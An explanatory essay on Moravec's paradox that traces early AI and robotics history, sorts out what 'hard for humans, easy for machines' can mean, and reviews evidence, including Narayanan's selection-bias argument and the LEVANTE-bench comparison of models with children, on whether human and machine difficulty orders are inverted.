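# Moravec's paradox and the order in which machines acquire human skills

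## The observation Moravec, Minsky and Brooks made

In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, wrote that it was "comparatively easy" to get computers to do as well as adults in intelligence tests or at checkers, but "difficult or impossible" to make them match a one-year-old in perception and mobility. The sentence grew into a general rule, now called Moravec's paradox, that what is hard for humans tends to be easy for machines, and the reverse. Marvin Minsky, who co-founded the artificial intelligence laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), and Rodney Brooks, who built robots there, made similar remarks in the 1980s. In 1994 the psychologist Steven Pinker reduced the idea to a slogan, though the four did not all make the same claim.

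### What the machines could do

The contrast came out of some thirty years of laboratory experience. In 1956 Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon wrote a program that found proofs of theorems in mathematical logic, a few of them new. Minsky (1982), in *Why People Think Computers Can't*, points out that college students found these problems quite hard. The same team's later General Problem Solver compared its current situation with its goal, then tried a method that the programmer had listed for that kind of difference. It also had to be given advice about which situations were better than others. Minsky likens this procedure to climbing a hill in the dark by always stepping upward, which works until the climber gets stuck on a small peak. Moravec (1991), in *The Universal Robot*, reports that by 1965 other programs proved theorems in geometry, solved calculus problems and played good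 checkers.

All of these programs started from a short, exact description that a person had typed in. A checkers position takes a few dozen symbols. Moravec (1984) explains in *Robots That Rove* that a good camera picture takes about a million numbers, one for the shade of each point. Nothing in that array marks where a teacup stops and the table begins. The researchers who first connected cameras and mechanical arms to computers, around 1965, used bright cubical blocks on a dark tabletop rather than objects like teacups. Moravec calls this "a caricature of a toddler learning hand-eye co-ordination". Their programs ran on more powerful computers than the ones that had handled chess and calculus, yet they could only sometimes, with luck, locate a block and grab it.

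Moravec later compared the two results. The reasoning programs did their jobs about as well and as fast as college freshmen. The best robot programs took hours to find and pick up a few blocks and often failed completely. He rated their performance "much worse than a six month old child".

The mobile robot Shakey was much better at planning than at seeing. The Stanford Research Institute (SRI) ran the Shakey project from 1966 to 1972, by the dates Kuipers gives in *An Introduction* to a retrospective on it. Shakey's planning program, STRIPS, had a list of primitive actions, with the conditions each one required and the changes it caused. It built plans by choosing actions whose results met the conditions for other actions. In Shakey's best-known task, the robot had to push a block off a platform. It needed a ramp to reach the block, so the plan was to find a wedge, push it against the platform,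 drive up and push the block off. STRIPS could also revise a plan when something went wrong, and Moravec still called it unmatched in 1984. Shakey's vision program, however, worked only among clean walls and a few large, smooth solids, and it needed about an hour to find a block and a ramp in a simple scene. The robot carried out the ramp plan only in pieces.

Moravec inherited the Stanford Cart, which Stanford engineers had built in the early 1960s, under a NASA contract, to study how to steer a lunar rover from Earth, as his thesis recounts. From 1973 to 1979 he wrote a program to drive it through cluttered rooms with only a television camera for a sensor. In *Pluto CMU Rover*, a paper on the cart's successor, he called this problem "harder than I had guessed". At each stop the camera slid sideways and took nine pictures. The program picked out small, high-contrast features, matched them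 from picture to picture and computed their distance. After the next move it searched for the same features again and inferred from their apparent motion how far the cart had travelled. Each metre took ten to fifteen minutes. *Rover Visual Obstacle Avoidance* (Moravec, 1981) reports that a 20-metre course took about five hours, which was about as long as the batteries lasted.

Moravec (1980) reports three full test runs of the cart in *Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation in the Real World*. The two indoor runs went nearly perfectly, although in one the battery ran down before the cart could get through the last gap. Outdoors, the program's estimate of the cart's position drifted, partly because shadows moved by up to half a metre while the computer was still processing the previous pictures, and the cart ran into a cardboard obstacle. The program never failed to detect a chair, but it missed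 the trees and rocks that Moravec had made from clean white cardboard about half the time, because their blank surfaces had no features to match. He noted the irony that Shakey could operate only among such plain solids. The same scene could thus be easy for one robot and hard for another, so "perception" was not a single task with a single difficulty.

Progress with robots was slow. In 1984 Moravec was happy to announce that a newer robot, Neptune, could cross a room in under an hour. By 1991 two desk-sized machines from Carnegie Mellon were among the hundred best chess players in the world, but someone had to type in the moves. Moravec judged that a machine to find and move the physical pieces would still have been complicated and unreliable.

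### What each of them claimed

In *The Universal Robot*, Moravec went beyond comparing two kinds of machine performance and wrote that "in an absolute sense, reasoning is much easier than perceiving and acting", which he attributed to evolution. He estimated that the average computer of 1991 was a million times more powerful than a person at arithmetic, roughly equal in narrow areas such as chess or theorem proving, and a million times less capable at perception, movement and common sense. He derived the last figure by comparing the human retina with programs that detect edges and motion, then scaling up to the whole brain, so it is an order-of-magnitude estimate at best.

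Moravec's claim about reasoning is narrower than it sounds, because he put common sense on the list of things computers were bad at. He remarked that a medical diagnosis program might prescribe an antibiotic for a broken bicycle. He also lowered his description of the level reasoning programs had reached, from "adult level" in 1988 to that of college freshmen in 1991. Moravec (2000) later wrote in *Robots, Re-Evolving Mind* that the first attempts had "merely matched single human beginners in razor-narrow tasks". In all three versions, computers could do respectable work on formal problems long before they could do the same with a table of blocks.

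Minsky's claim is about people. In the late 1960s he and his colleague Seymour Papert set out to build a robot that would play with children's blocks. Minsky (1986), in *Easy Things Are Hard*, a section of his book *The Society of Mind*, lists what this required: a hand with touch sensors, a camera, and programs to find the edges of blocks, recognise the hand itself, use touch to check what the camera had reported, and check that each planned step had really happened. No single method was enough. In a passage quoted by Singh in *Examining the Society of Mind*, Minsky explains that the robot could rarely make out an object's shape by vision alone, and that the programs also had to draw on knowledge of which objects were likely to be there. Minsky and Papert also had to work out how a program could follow a rule unrelated to seeing or moving, that a tower builder must not take a block out of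 the tower to use as the next block. Any adult regards that rule as too obvious to mention.

From this Minsky concluded that many everyday problems are more complicated than the puzzles and games that adults consider hard, and that "we're least aware of what our minds do best". People notice their own thinking mainly when it runs into trouble, and he warned elsewhere in the book that they therefore cannot trust their offhand judgements about which of their abilities are simple. Minsky's claim is weaker than Moravec's because it does not imply that whatever people find hard will be easy for a machine, but it is also broader because his hard problems include planning and common sense. He had already written in 1982 that anyone who can follow an ordinary conversation must have most of the mental power of the greatest thinkers. His laboratory acted on the same view, and its *Artificial Intelligence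 Progress Report* rated blocks and children's stories as better research material than puzzles, games and theorem proving.

In his 2002 book *Flesh and Machines*, Brooks recalled that the field had once identified intelligence with what "highly educated male scientists found challenging", such as chess, symbolic integration and theorem proving. Nobody counted what a child of four or five does without effort, such as telling a coffee cup from a chair, walking on two legs or getting from the bedroom to the living room. He responded in the 1980s by building robots with "No cognition. Just sensing and action." *Intelligence without Reason* (Brooks, 1991) names situatedness and embodiment as the two cornerstones of this approach. Situatedness means that a robot deals directly with the world around it, not with an abstract description of it, and embodiment means that it does so through a physical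 body. Brooks also pointed out that Shakey, the Cart and the French robot Hilare had all relied on computers that were not on board.

Moravec agreed that robotics should build up from the bottom, but he expected conventional AI to keep perfecting its reasoning programs until someone could join the two. Brooks wanted to leave the reasoning programs out. Everything Moravec observed about checkers and blocks could be true even if Brooks drew the wrong lesson from it.

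Pinker's version, in *The Language Instinct*, is the most general and the most quoted. In his view, what researchers had chiefly learned from three and a half decades of work on AI was that "the hard problems are easy and the easy problems are hard". His examples of easy problems are things a four-year-old can do: recognising a face, lifting a pencil, walking across a room and answering a question. Answering a question is a language skill, and Moravec's sentence did not mention language. Pinker also forecast that machines would threaten the jobs of stock analysts, petrochemical engineers and parole board members, while gardeners, receptionists and cooks would be safe for decades. Neither Moravec's sentence nor Minsky's contains a forecast about jobs.

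None of the four measured how hard a broad sample of tasks is for people and for machines. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan makes this criticism in *Fact checking Moravec's paradox*, arguing that nobody has ever tested the rule and that it reflects which tasks researchers choose to work on.

### Terms for present-day systems

Moravec's contemporaries wrote their programs by hand, rule by rule, whereas the systems in today's version of the argument mostly learn from data. A *language model* is a program that has learned from a very large body of text to predict how a text continues, which lets it answer questions, write and hold conversations. A *vision-language model* is a language model that also takes images or video as input. A *robot control policy* is the part of a robot's software that takes in current sensor readings, such as camera images and joint positions, and outputs the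 next movement. Engineers can write a policy by hand, or a robot can learn one from human demonstrations or trial and error.

A *benchmark* is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which lets researchers compare systems with each other or with people. *Chance level* is the score that guessing would give. On a test with four options per question, chance level is 25%, so a score of 27% is almost no evidence of a model's ability, even if the questions look hard.

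### The ages at which children acquire skills

Moravec chose a one-year-old for his comparison and Pinker a four-year-old. Both comparisons assume that a child's age tells us something definite about the child's abilities, which is true up to a point. In *Common Sense*, a chapter of a later book, Minsky has an imaginary child psychologist say that you can tell much about what a child is likely to know from age alone. The *age of acquisition* of a skill is the age at which a given share of children, usually half or three quarters, can do it.

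The ages below come from four sources. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) publishes checklists of what at least 75% of children can do by a given age. A World Health Organization (WHO) study from 2006 followed 816 children in five countries until they could walk. In 2001, Henry Wellman, David Cross and Julanne Watson pooled the results of many false-belief tasks, in which children say what a story character with a mistaken belief will think or do. The Common Core standards set out what many American schools expect pupils to learn in each grade.

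| Skill | Usual age | What the age stands for | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looks for a toy after watching someone hide it | 12 months | At least 75% of children | CDC |
| Picks up crumbs between thumb and forefinger | 12 months | At least 75% of children | CDC |
| Walks alone | 12 months | Half of children | WHO |
| Stacks two small objects | 15 months | At least 75% of children | CDC |
| Puts two words together | 2 years | At least 75% of children | CDC |
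| Passes a false-belief task | About 3 years 8 months | Half of answers correct | Wellman and colleagues |
| Counts to ten | 5 years | At least 75% of children | CDC |
| Knows the products of one-digit numbers by heart | 8 to 9 years | School target | Common Core |
| Solves a linear equation with one unknown | 13 to 14 years | School target | Common Core |

The one-year-old in Moravec's comparison can typically find a hidden toy and pick up crumbs, and has an even chance of walking. The age listed for a milestone like walking depends a good deal on the cut-off. The CDC, which uses a stricter one, lists walking without support at 18 months, and the slowest healthy children in the WHO study took nearly that long.

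The choice of test can shift the age even further. A child searching for a hidden toy must both remember it and reach for it. In 1987 the developmental psychologist Renée Baillargeon used a test that required no reaching. She showed infants a screen that appeared to swing through the space where a hidden box stood, and infants of about four months looked longer at this than at a physically possible event. This suggests that some grasp of hidden objects arrives eight months before the age in the table, though psychologists still dispute what longer looking proves.

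The two school entries are a different kind of number. Nearly every healthy child learns to walk without lessons, but children learn to solve equations because someone teaches them, at an age the curriculum sets. Many adults cannot solve equations.

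## What it means for an order of difficulty to be inverted

Moravec's 1988 sentence describes some skills as "easy" to give computers and others as "difficult", but it gives no way to measure difficulty. Later writers have read it as at least five different claims: that reasoning needs less computation than perception, that it takes less engineering effort, that machines achieved it earlier, that today's systems score higher on it, or that machines will continue to take over reasoning work first. People often shift from one claim to another, but each needs its own evidence because some could be true while others are false.

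### Five claims under one name

The claim about computation concerns the number of elementary operations a task requires. *Moravec's paradox comes from the availability heuristic*, a post on the forum LessWrong, suggests that this is close to what Moravec originally meant, and distinguishes it from the general rule now named after him. The claim could be tested by counting the operations that the most efficient known programs need to reach the same human standard in reasoning and in perception. Such a count gives only an upper limit on what a task requires, because a more efficient program may be found.

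Chess fits this claim well. Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, point out that playing far better than Magnus Carlsen, whom many consider the greatest player ever, is "not difficult from a computational perspective". It is harder to estimate how much computation perception and open-ended reasoning need. Erdil (2024), in *Moravec's paradox and its implications*, estimates that the brain has about 100 trillion connections between nerve cells, each active 1 to 100 times a second. That makes 10<sup>14</sup> to 10<sup>16</sup> operations a second, roughly what one H100, a chip for AI work, can do. This estimate covers the whole brain and doesn't separate seeing from reasoning. Erdil also thinks that leading AI systems already use more computation than a brain does. The claim is therefore much better supported for chess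 than for the kind of reasoning that language models do.

Engineering effort is separate from computation, because a program that needs little computation to run can still take decades to invent. Evidence of that effort would be years of work, money and failed attempts. In *Fact checking Moravec's paradox*, Narayanan notes that most of the ideas behind deep learning, the method that made computers good at recognising objects around 2012, already existed in the 1980s. On his account, the missing step was running it on graphics processors. If so, vision was hard because it needed a lot of computation, and the number of years until it worked would overstate how much invention it took.

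How much effort a skill takes also depends on whether one counts earlier training. *Moravec's Paradox and the Robot Olympics* (2025), by the robotics company Physical Intelligence, describes teaching a robot to turn a sock inside out with about eight hours of task data. The company started from a model it had already trained on a large amount of other robot data. When it started instead from an ordinary vision-language model, the robot completed none of the tasks in the trial. Eight hours is therefore the data needed to add one more skill to a trained model, and the first skill takes far more.

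The claim that machines reached reasoning earlier has to be supported with dates. Erdil notes that computers could multiply ten-digit numbers in the 1950s but could not match people at marking every cat in a photograph until the 2010s. Broader skills are harder to date. A timeline in CodeSOTA's *Moravec's Paradox*, a popular web page, dates mathematics to 1956 and facial recognition to 2014, but the 1956 program by Newell, Shaw and Simon handled only logic. A fair comparison would hold both skills to the same standard, such as the performance of a typical adult. Even then, machines may have reached one skill first only because researchers started working on it first.

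The easiest claim to check is that today's systems score higher on reasoning than on physical tasks, though the answer can change with every new model. Checking it requires human scores on the same tasks. Physical Intelligence notes that language models can solve International Mathematical Olympiad problems at gold-medal level, and reports that its own robot succeeded in 52% of attempts, on average, at chores such as washing a greasy pan. We can compare the two results only because we know roughly how people do on each task, since very few could win the medal and most adults can wash a pan.

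The claim that reasoning work will be automated first is a forecast, so only predictions written down beforehand can test it. In December 2024, Erdil predicted that AI would take over the abstract parts of mathematics and science, software engineering, and the writing of novels and music before the work of car mechanics, plumbers and surgeons. *A theory-based AI automation exposure index* (2025) applies similar reasoning to jobs across the United States.

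Past difficulty is an unreliable guide here. Physical Intelligence took its chores from a list by Benjie Holson, who had chosen tasks he thought robots could not yet do. Holson told Scientific American that he had "wildly underestimated" robots with cameras and simple grippers, and that they had managed almost all of the tasks within three months. One surprise does not refute the forecast, and a robot that fails about half the time has not automated a chore. The order in which jobs change also depends on more than what machines can do. Erdil expects people to keep senior management posts for legal and social reasons, even where AI could do much of the work.

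### Hard for whom, and by what measure

All five claims compare machines with people, so they also need a measure of what people find hard. Four are in common use: the age at which people acquire a skill, the share of adults who succeed at it, the effort it seems to take, and the years of training it requires. These measures agree for many tasks, such as playing the violin well, which people learn late, few adults can do, and takes both concentration and years of training. Playing the violin also depends on perception and movement, so tasks that rely on these abilities can't all be assumed to be easy for people.

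Other tasks are hard by one measure and easy by another. Reading is learned late and takes years of schooling, yet a practised reader cannot look at a word without reading it. Nearly any child can learn the rules of checkers in an afternoon, but learning to beat a strong adult takes much longer, so the difficulty of checkers depends on the standard of play. Hardly anyone can multiply two ten-digit numbers mentally, though a patient twelve-year-old can do it on paper.

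Erdil suggests that people also judge a task's difficulty by how far the best performers are ahead of the typical person. Chess looks hard because grandmasters are far better than everyone else, and muscle control looks easy because most people are about equally good at it. The 2025 index of automation exposure uses this spread in human performance as its measure of difficulty. But the spread can also be small because a task is too hard for everyone, such as multiplying fifty-digit numbers mentally in a second. Goldfeder and colleagues make a related point about Carlsen, who is good at chess only by comparison with other people.

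Machine difficulty can also be measured by when a system first succeeded, how much computation it needs, how much training data it needs, or how accurate it is now. Holson's list, which rates chores bronze, silver or gold by difficulty, shows how these measures can conflict. He rated using a key gold and making a peanut butter sandwich silver, but Physical Intelligence found the sandwich harder because the robot had to scoop and spread with delicate force. The robot failed to earn gold for hanging an inside-out dress shirt because its gripper was too wide for the sleeve, a problem that a narrower gripper might have solved but more data or computation would not.

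In a comment under the LessWrong post, a reader goes further and doubts that difficulty has a single scale. Suppose we rate the computational demands of seeing and of manipulating symbols from 0 to 10, where each step up multiplies the demand by a large factor. In the comment's made-up figures, people find seeing tasks easy at 8 and hard at 9, while they find juggling three symbols easy at 0.5 and thirty symbols very hard at 1.5. "Easy for a person" would then correspond to very different amounts of computation in the two domains.

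### Laundry and shoelaces

Folding laundry and tying shoelaces are common examples of things that anyone can do and robots cannot. They are easy for adults by almost any measure, but toddlers cannot do them.

*Shoe Lacing Advice / Instruction Sheet*, written for British parents by North Cheshire and Mersey NHS, says that most children lack the dexterity to tie their laces until they are between five and seven. In the age norms that Klimon, Koryukov and colleagues (2015) compiled from Russian kindergarten programmes for *Formation of social and household skills in children with hand defects*, children fasten their laces with an adult's help at three and alone at four. The British figure is a rule of thumb and the Russian one is a teaching goal, so neither is as solid as the age at which half of children walk, but both put the skill well past toddlerhood.

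Folding is similar. In *Young Children's Housework Participation in Taiwan*, Lee and Tang (2022) asked 775 parents of preschoolers aged three to six how independently their children did various chores, on a scale from 1 (not at all) to 5 (alone). Folding their own clothes averaged about 3, so the typical child still needed a good deal of help. Putting shoes in order averaged 4.66, and washing cups and lunch boxes 2.26. The parents were not a random sample, and some may never have asked their children to fold anything. Still, a robot that folded a basket of laundry by itself would be doing something many five-year-olds cannot.

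Whether a skill counts as easy or hard, and so whether a machine has inverted the order in which children learn skills, depends on which skills are compared. Children typically pass false-belief tasks before they can tie their laces, and they learn to solve linear equations years later. A machine that passed a written false-belief test but could not tie a lace would be following the children's order. If it could also solve a linear equation, it would have inverted the order of equations and laces.

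### Counting inversions

An *inversion* is a pair of tasks in which the one that is harder for people is easier for machines. This definition requires one measure of difficulty for people and one for machines. Fortune's *Backflips are easy, stairs are hard* (2025) gives an example that involves no reasoning. Humanoid robots can do backflips, which are difficult for people, but many still struggle to climb stairs.

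One such pair proves little, because any two rankings that disagree anywhere contain at least one inversion. For a whole list of tasks, the natural step is to compare every possible pair. Statisticians call a pair *concordant* if both rankings put it in the same order and *discordant* if they put it in opposite orders. Kendall's tau is the number of concordant pairs minus the number of discordant pairs, divided by the number of all pairs:

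τ = (C − D) / (n(n − 1)/2)

Here C and D are the two counts and n is the number of tasks, assuming no ties. Tau is 1 if the rankings are identical, −1 if one is the reverse of the other, and tends to be near 0 if they are unrelated.

The table lists six invented tasks, A to F, where rank 1 is the easiest. The last two columns compare each task only with those below it, so every pair counts once.

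| Task | Rank for people | Rank for machines | Concordant pairs | Discordant pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 6 | 0 | 5 |
| B | 2 | 4 | 1 | 3 |
| C | 3 | 5 | 0 | 3 |
| D | 4 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| E | 5 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| F | 6 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | | | 2 | 13 |

Task A, the easiest for people, is the hardest for machines, so it forms an inversion with all five others. The two rankings agree on only two pairs, B with C and D with E. Tau is (2 − 13)/15 = −11/15, or about −0.73. If you picked two of these tasks at random, the chance that the one harder for people is easier for machines would be 13 in 15.

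A tau from a short list of tasks needs caution because it can be large by chance. If the machine ranks of six tasks were shuffled at random, tau would typically land about 0.35 above or below zero, and it would be −0.73 or lower about once in 36 shuffles. With a hundred tasks, the typical scatter shrinks to about 0.07. These figures don't account for how the tasks were chosen, which can push tau in either direction.

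Tau can also hide the contrast Moravec described. Suppose that people rank three seeing tasks 1 to 3 and three arithmetic problems 4 to 6. Machines find all the arithmetic easier than all the seeing, but within each group they agree with people that a cluttered picture is harder than a plain one and a long sum is harder than a short one. The machine ranks are then 4, 5, 6, 1, 2, 3. All nine pairs that mix seeing and arithmetic are inversions, and the six pairs within a group are concordant, so tau is only −0.2. Moravec's contrast between perception and reasoning would hold perfectly here, but the popular slogan about everything hard and everything easy would describe the ranks poorly.

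### Reversed or merely unrelated

The slogan implies a tau close to −1. The LessWrong post makes a weaker claim, that the two orders are "just not particularly aligned at all", which would put tau near 0. It lists single-digit arithmetic as easy for both people and computers, and geopolitical forecasting as hard for both. *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (2021) likewise says only that it is "often" easier to get machines to do what people find very hard, and cites the psychologist Gary Marcus for the point that some games that are easy for people are much harder for AI than Go. Erdil agrees that the correlation is weak at best but rejects the idea that the two kinds of difficulty are unrelated. He argues that brains and artificial neural networks work on similar principles, so one would expect a correlation, but that natural selection has obscured it.

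If the order were reversed, anyone could predict which tasks will be hard for machines by reading the human list backwards, whereas an unrelated order allows no prediction. Either order would undermine a label such as "this model is at the level of a six-year-old", which leads people to assume that the model can do what younger children do and cannot do what only older children manage. That assumption needs a tau close to +1. At 0, a task that is easier than another for children is equally likely to be easier or harder for the model, and even at +0.5, a quarter of all pairs are inversions. One can therefore doubt an age label without believing in Moravec's paradox, because the label is unreliable even if the two orders agree loosely.

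## Whether the inversion comes from the choice of tasks

Any measured correlation between human and machine difficulty depends on which tasks are included. In *Fact checking Moravec's paradox* (January 2026), Narayanan argues that the way AI researchers choose tasks would by itself produce a negative correlation.

### The tasks nobody mentions

Narayanan says a proper test of the rule would take a sample of tasks, measure how hard each one is for people and for AI, and plot the results. Researchers he respects repeat the rule as fact without such a test. *A theory-based AI automation exposure index* counts Moravec's paradox as one of four factors that make a task easy to automate, and so assumes the relation that the test would have to measure.

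Narayanan then sorts tasks into four groups, by whether they are easy or hard for people and for machines. Countless tasks are easy for both, such as judging how bright a picture is or playing tic-tac-toe, and programmers routinely solve thousands of them. Countless others are hard for both, such as predicting stock prices, picking hit songs or reading undeciphered scripts. Narayanan adds NP-complete problems, for which nobody knows an exact method that stays fast as the problem grows. Serious researchers work on easier, approximate versions of these problems.

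Tasks that differ in difficulty for people and machines get the most attention. Researchers like tasks such as playing soccer, which is easy for people and hard for machines, because human players prove that they are possible. Companies spend heavily on web search, which is hard for people and easy for machines, because it makes their users more productive. Anyone who draws examples only from these two groups will see a strong negative correlation between difficulty for people and difficulty for machines, whatever is true of tasks in general.

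*Moravec's paradox comes from the availability heuristic* had already made a similar argument about memory, that people forget the results that match their expectations. Its examples of tasks that are hard for both people and machines include protein folding, which means working out a protein's shape. A reader replied that AlphaFold, a program that does this, seemed to make mistakes only where the problem was extremely hard or unsolved. If so, protein folding already no longer belonged among the tasks that are hard for both. Such a change makes news, so a task tends to attract attention just when it starts to fit the paradox.

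### How much the selection can distort

Suppose there are 400 tasks, 100 in each of Narayanan's four groups. Knowing that a task is hard for people then says nothing about whether it is hard for machines. When each task is simply easy or hard, statisticians measure the correlation with the coefficient phi:

φ = (ad − bc) / √((a + b)(c + d)(a + c)(b + d))

Here a is the number of tasks that are easy for both people and machines, d is the number that are hard for both, and b and c are the numbers of tasks that are easy for one and hard for the other. Like tau, phi runs from −1 to 1. With 100 tasks in every group, the numerator is 10,000 − 10,000, so phi is 0.

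Now suppose that people mention only 10 of the 100 tasks in each of the two dull groups, but every task in the other two. The numerator becomes 10 × 10 − 100 × 100 = −9,900. Each of the four sums under the root is 110, so the denominator is 110², or 12,100. Phi is −9,900/12,100, about −0.82, even though the tasks are the same.

The size of the effect depends on how much people leave out. If they mention a share k of the dull tasks, phi in this example is (k − 1)/(k + 1). Mentioning half of them gives −0.33, so people have to leave out far more than half to produce anything like the inversion in the slogan. But leaving out that many produces a negative phi from very different starting points, as the table shows for 400 tasks.

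| Tasks in each group where people and machines agree | Tasks in each group where they differ | Phi for all 400 tasks | Phi if people mention one in ten of the dull tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 50 | +0.50 | −0.54 |
| 100 | 100 | 0 | −0.82 |
| 50 | 150 | −0.50 | −0.94 |

Someone who hears only the interesting examples would see a clearly negative correlation in all three cases. The familiar examples are therefore weak evidence for the slogan and no evidence against it. Narayanan's argument leaves open whether the true correlation is positive, negative or zero.

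A true figure may not even exist. Narayanan calls the supply of dull tasks endless, and an endless supply has no natural proportion of each kind of task. Someone could raise phi by counting tic-tac-toe on different boards as separate tasks, all easy for both humans and machines. A correlation across "all tasks" has no meaning until someone specifies how to sample them.

The choice of tasks also cannot create an inversion between two particular tasks. Researchers in the 1960s worked on both block-stacking and theorem-proving, and the block-stacking programs performed much worse. Narayanan's argument undermines the inference from a few such pairs to a general rule.

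### Tasks that psychologists chose

One reply to Narayanan is to use a set of tasks that someone else chose in advance, for reasons unrelated to machines. Developmental psychologists have put together such sets for decades. A test for children of many ages must include items that almost all of them pass and items that most of them fail, so it cannot leave out the dull tasks.

In *LEVANTE-bench*, Tan, Cardinal and colleagues (2026) compared vision-language models with 1,547 children aged 5 to 12 on such a test. The test comes from the Learning Variability Network Exchange (LEVANTE), a project that distributes tests of children's learning and collects the answers. The children lived in Colombia (1,020), Germany (339) and Canada (188), and gave 309,108 answers across six tasks.

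| Task | What the child or model does | Chance level |
|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary | Matches a word to one of four pictures | 25% |
| Sentence understanding | Matches a sentence to one of four pictures | 25% |
| Mathematics | Answers questions on numbers, arithmetic and fractions, with four options | 25% |
| Matrix reasoning | Picks the missing picture in a three-by-three pattern from four options | 25% |
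| Theory of mind | Answers questions about what characters in a story believe and feel | 25% to 50% |
| Mental rotation | Decides which of two shapes is a turned copy and which a mirror image | 50% |

Psychologists wrote the questions, but Tan and colleagues chose the sample partly to suit the models. They picked these six from a larger set because models could process them and because they used a simple multiple-choice format. They also dropped the items in which a child marks a position on a number line.

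Most of the children saw only some of the items, because the test program gave harder items to children who were doing well. A raw percentage would therefore make an able child with hard questions look the same as a weaker child with easy ones. Tan and colleagues used an *item-response model*, which estimates an ability θ for each child and a difficulty δ for each item from the whole pattern of answers. In its simplest form, the probability that child i answers item j correctly is

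P = e^(θᵢ − δⱼ) / (1 + e^(θᵢ − δⱼ))

A child whose ability equals the item's difficulty has a 50% chance of answering correctly, and a child one unit above it has about 73%. The researchers added a lower limit on this chance to account for guessing, and for mental rotation they let items differ in how sharply they separate strong children from weak ones. With these estimates they could calculate how every child would probably have done on every item, and average the results to get each task's difficulty.

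They tested 22 models. Nineteen were open-weight models, which anyone can download, and had between 256 million and 38 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. The other three were the commercial models GPT 5.3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash. Each model answered every English item at least ten times, with the options reordered between runs.

Across the six tasks, those that were harder for children also tended to be harder for models, which is the opposite of what the slogan predicts. This correlation was stronger for larger and more accurate models. But even the commercial models agreed with the children less than two random halves of the children agreed with each other, mainly because the models scored high in vocabulary and very low in mental rotation. With only six tasks, one unusual task can change the correlation a lot.

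All the models performed roughly at chance on mental rotation. Tan and colleagues tried many wordings of the question on some of the smaller models, but none reliably produced better-than-chance results after correction for a model's preference for the first or second option. Three models with extra training in spatial reasoning did no better. Special-purpose vision networks can do mental rotation very well, so the task is hard for current vision-language models rather than for machines in general. The other task on which the models did badly, matrix reasoning, is common in intelligence tests, which Moravec listed in 1988 among the things that were comparatively easy for computers. The models were given the patterns as pictures, which may explain part of their failure.

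Within each task, item difficulty for models had a weak, mostly positive correlation with item difficulty for children. The mathematics results show why. Tan and colleagues compared each group's accuracy on each type of question with its average in mathematics. Relative to these averages, models did better than children at fractions and multiplication and worse at addition. Counting objects in a picture was the hardest type for the models. Children learn to count long before they learn fractions, so the inversion appears even within a single school subject.

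A model can be relatively weak at addition and still add better than any child in the study. GPT 5.3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro answered every mathematics item in the item-level analysis correctly, so their results gave no order of difficulty to compare. The inversion in mathematics describes the average of all the models, most of which were small. Small models were also sensitive to wording. One with 0.8 billion parameters went from 30% to 57% in mathematics when the prompt told it to work step by step.

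In mental rotation, children did better with flat shapes, while models did better with three-dimensional ones. The models were close to guessing overall, so that difference may mean little. Children also found some types of theory-of-mind question harder than others, while the models scored about the same on all of them. In sentence understanding, the same types of sentence were hard for both children and models.

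Tan and colleagues also tested whether models made the same mistakes as children. For each item they took d, the share of children of similar ability who chose each option, and m, the share of a model's runs that chose it. They then summed d × ln(d/m) over the options to get the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the two sets of shares are identical and grows as they differ more. In mathematics, sentence understanding and theory of mind, small models' answers were closest to those of less able children, who were often younger, and large models' answers were closest to those of more able children. In vocabulary and matrix reasoning, the match depended more on the particular model.

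That pattern may reflect how often models err more than which errors they make. Suppose 90% of children answer an item correctly and 10% choose the same wrong option. A model that is right in all ten runs gets a divergence of about 2.4, because the formula heavily penalises any option that children choose and the model never does. A model that spreads its runs evenly over the four options gets about 1.1, so by this measure guessing is closer to the children's answers than perfect accuracy is.

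LEVANTE-bench cannot settle Moravec's claim about one-year-olds, because its youngest children were five and could already walk, pick up crumbs and look for hidden toys. None of its six tasks involves moving around or handling objects, and the planned extension to younger children starts at age two. The study counts against the broad slogan, but it leaves out the infant and motor skills for which the case is supposed to be strongest. The items are also available online, so some models may have been trained on them. Tan and colleagues consider this a minor problem because they do not rely on absolute scores. But a model can recall a hard item as easily as an easy one, so training on the items could also weaken the match in item difficulty.

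### Difficulty within one kind of task

The commenter who doubted that difficulty has a single scale also suggested that, within any one kind of task, the order of difficulty might be almost the same for people and computers. The mismatch would then be between kinds of task. Studies of individual questions mostly find agreement within a domain, though it is far from perfect.

Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues (2024), in *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, tested 32 models, the newest being versions of GPT-4 from 2023. The tasks were additions, anagrams, questions about cities, science questions and exercises in transforming text. For each kind of task, they used a feature that matched how hard people expect a question to be, such as the number of carries in an addition or the number of letters in an anagram. They converted these features to a scale from 0 to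 100, the percentage of people whom others would expect to fail. Adding 24,427 and 7,120 scored about 35.

The models were less accurate on questions that people expected humans to find harder, and the correlation was high in every case except one family of models on addition. But the models also failed on very easy questions, and in most domains no difficulty level was low enough to make errors improbable. GPT-4 improved on its predecessor mainly on questions of medium and high difficulty. The difficulty scale is based on the expectations of participants who were mostly not experts. The study tested models that have since been superseded, and it excluded those that used outside tools or sophisticated reasoning techniques.

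Later work has found the same broad agreement in newer systems. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) measured the difficulty of programming tasks by how long they take skilled people. Models completed longer tasks less often, and the logarithm of human time accounted for about 80% of the variation in success. *Comparing Human and Language Models Sentence Processing Difficulties on Complex Structures* (2025) ranked seven types of difficult sentence, and larger models generally came closer to the human order. The main mismatch involved sentences that lead a reader into a wrong first interpretation, which were harder for models than the other types.

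In word puzzles, models and people often find the same items hard, but there are exceptions. In *The Shared Word* (2026), a study of Dutch puzzles, models generally did better on puzzles that more people had solved. One of the stronger small models solved 18% of the puzzles that all three human judgments got wrong and 47% of those that all three got right. GPT-5.6 Sol, a far more capable model, solved 72.5% of the 43 puzzles that all three human judgments got wrong. By contrast, *Orthographic Constraint Satisfaction and Human Difficulty Alignment in Large Language Models* (2025) lists words that most people found in a spelling puzzle but models almost always missed. More than 80% of people found each of the words "loll" and "illicit", for example, and models missed them 98% of the time.

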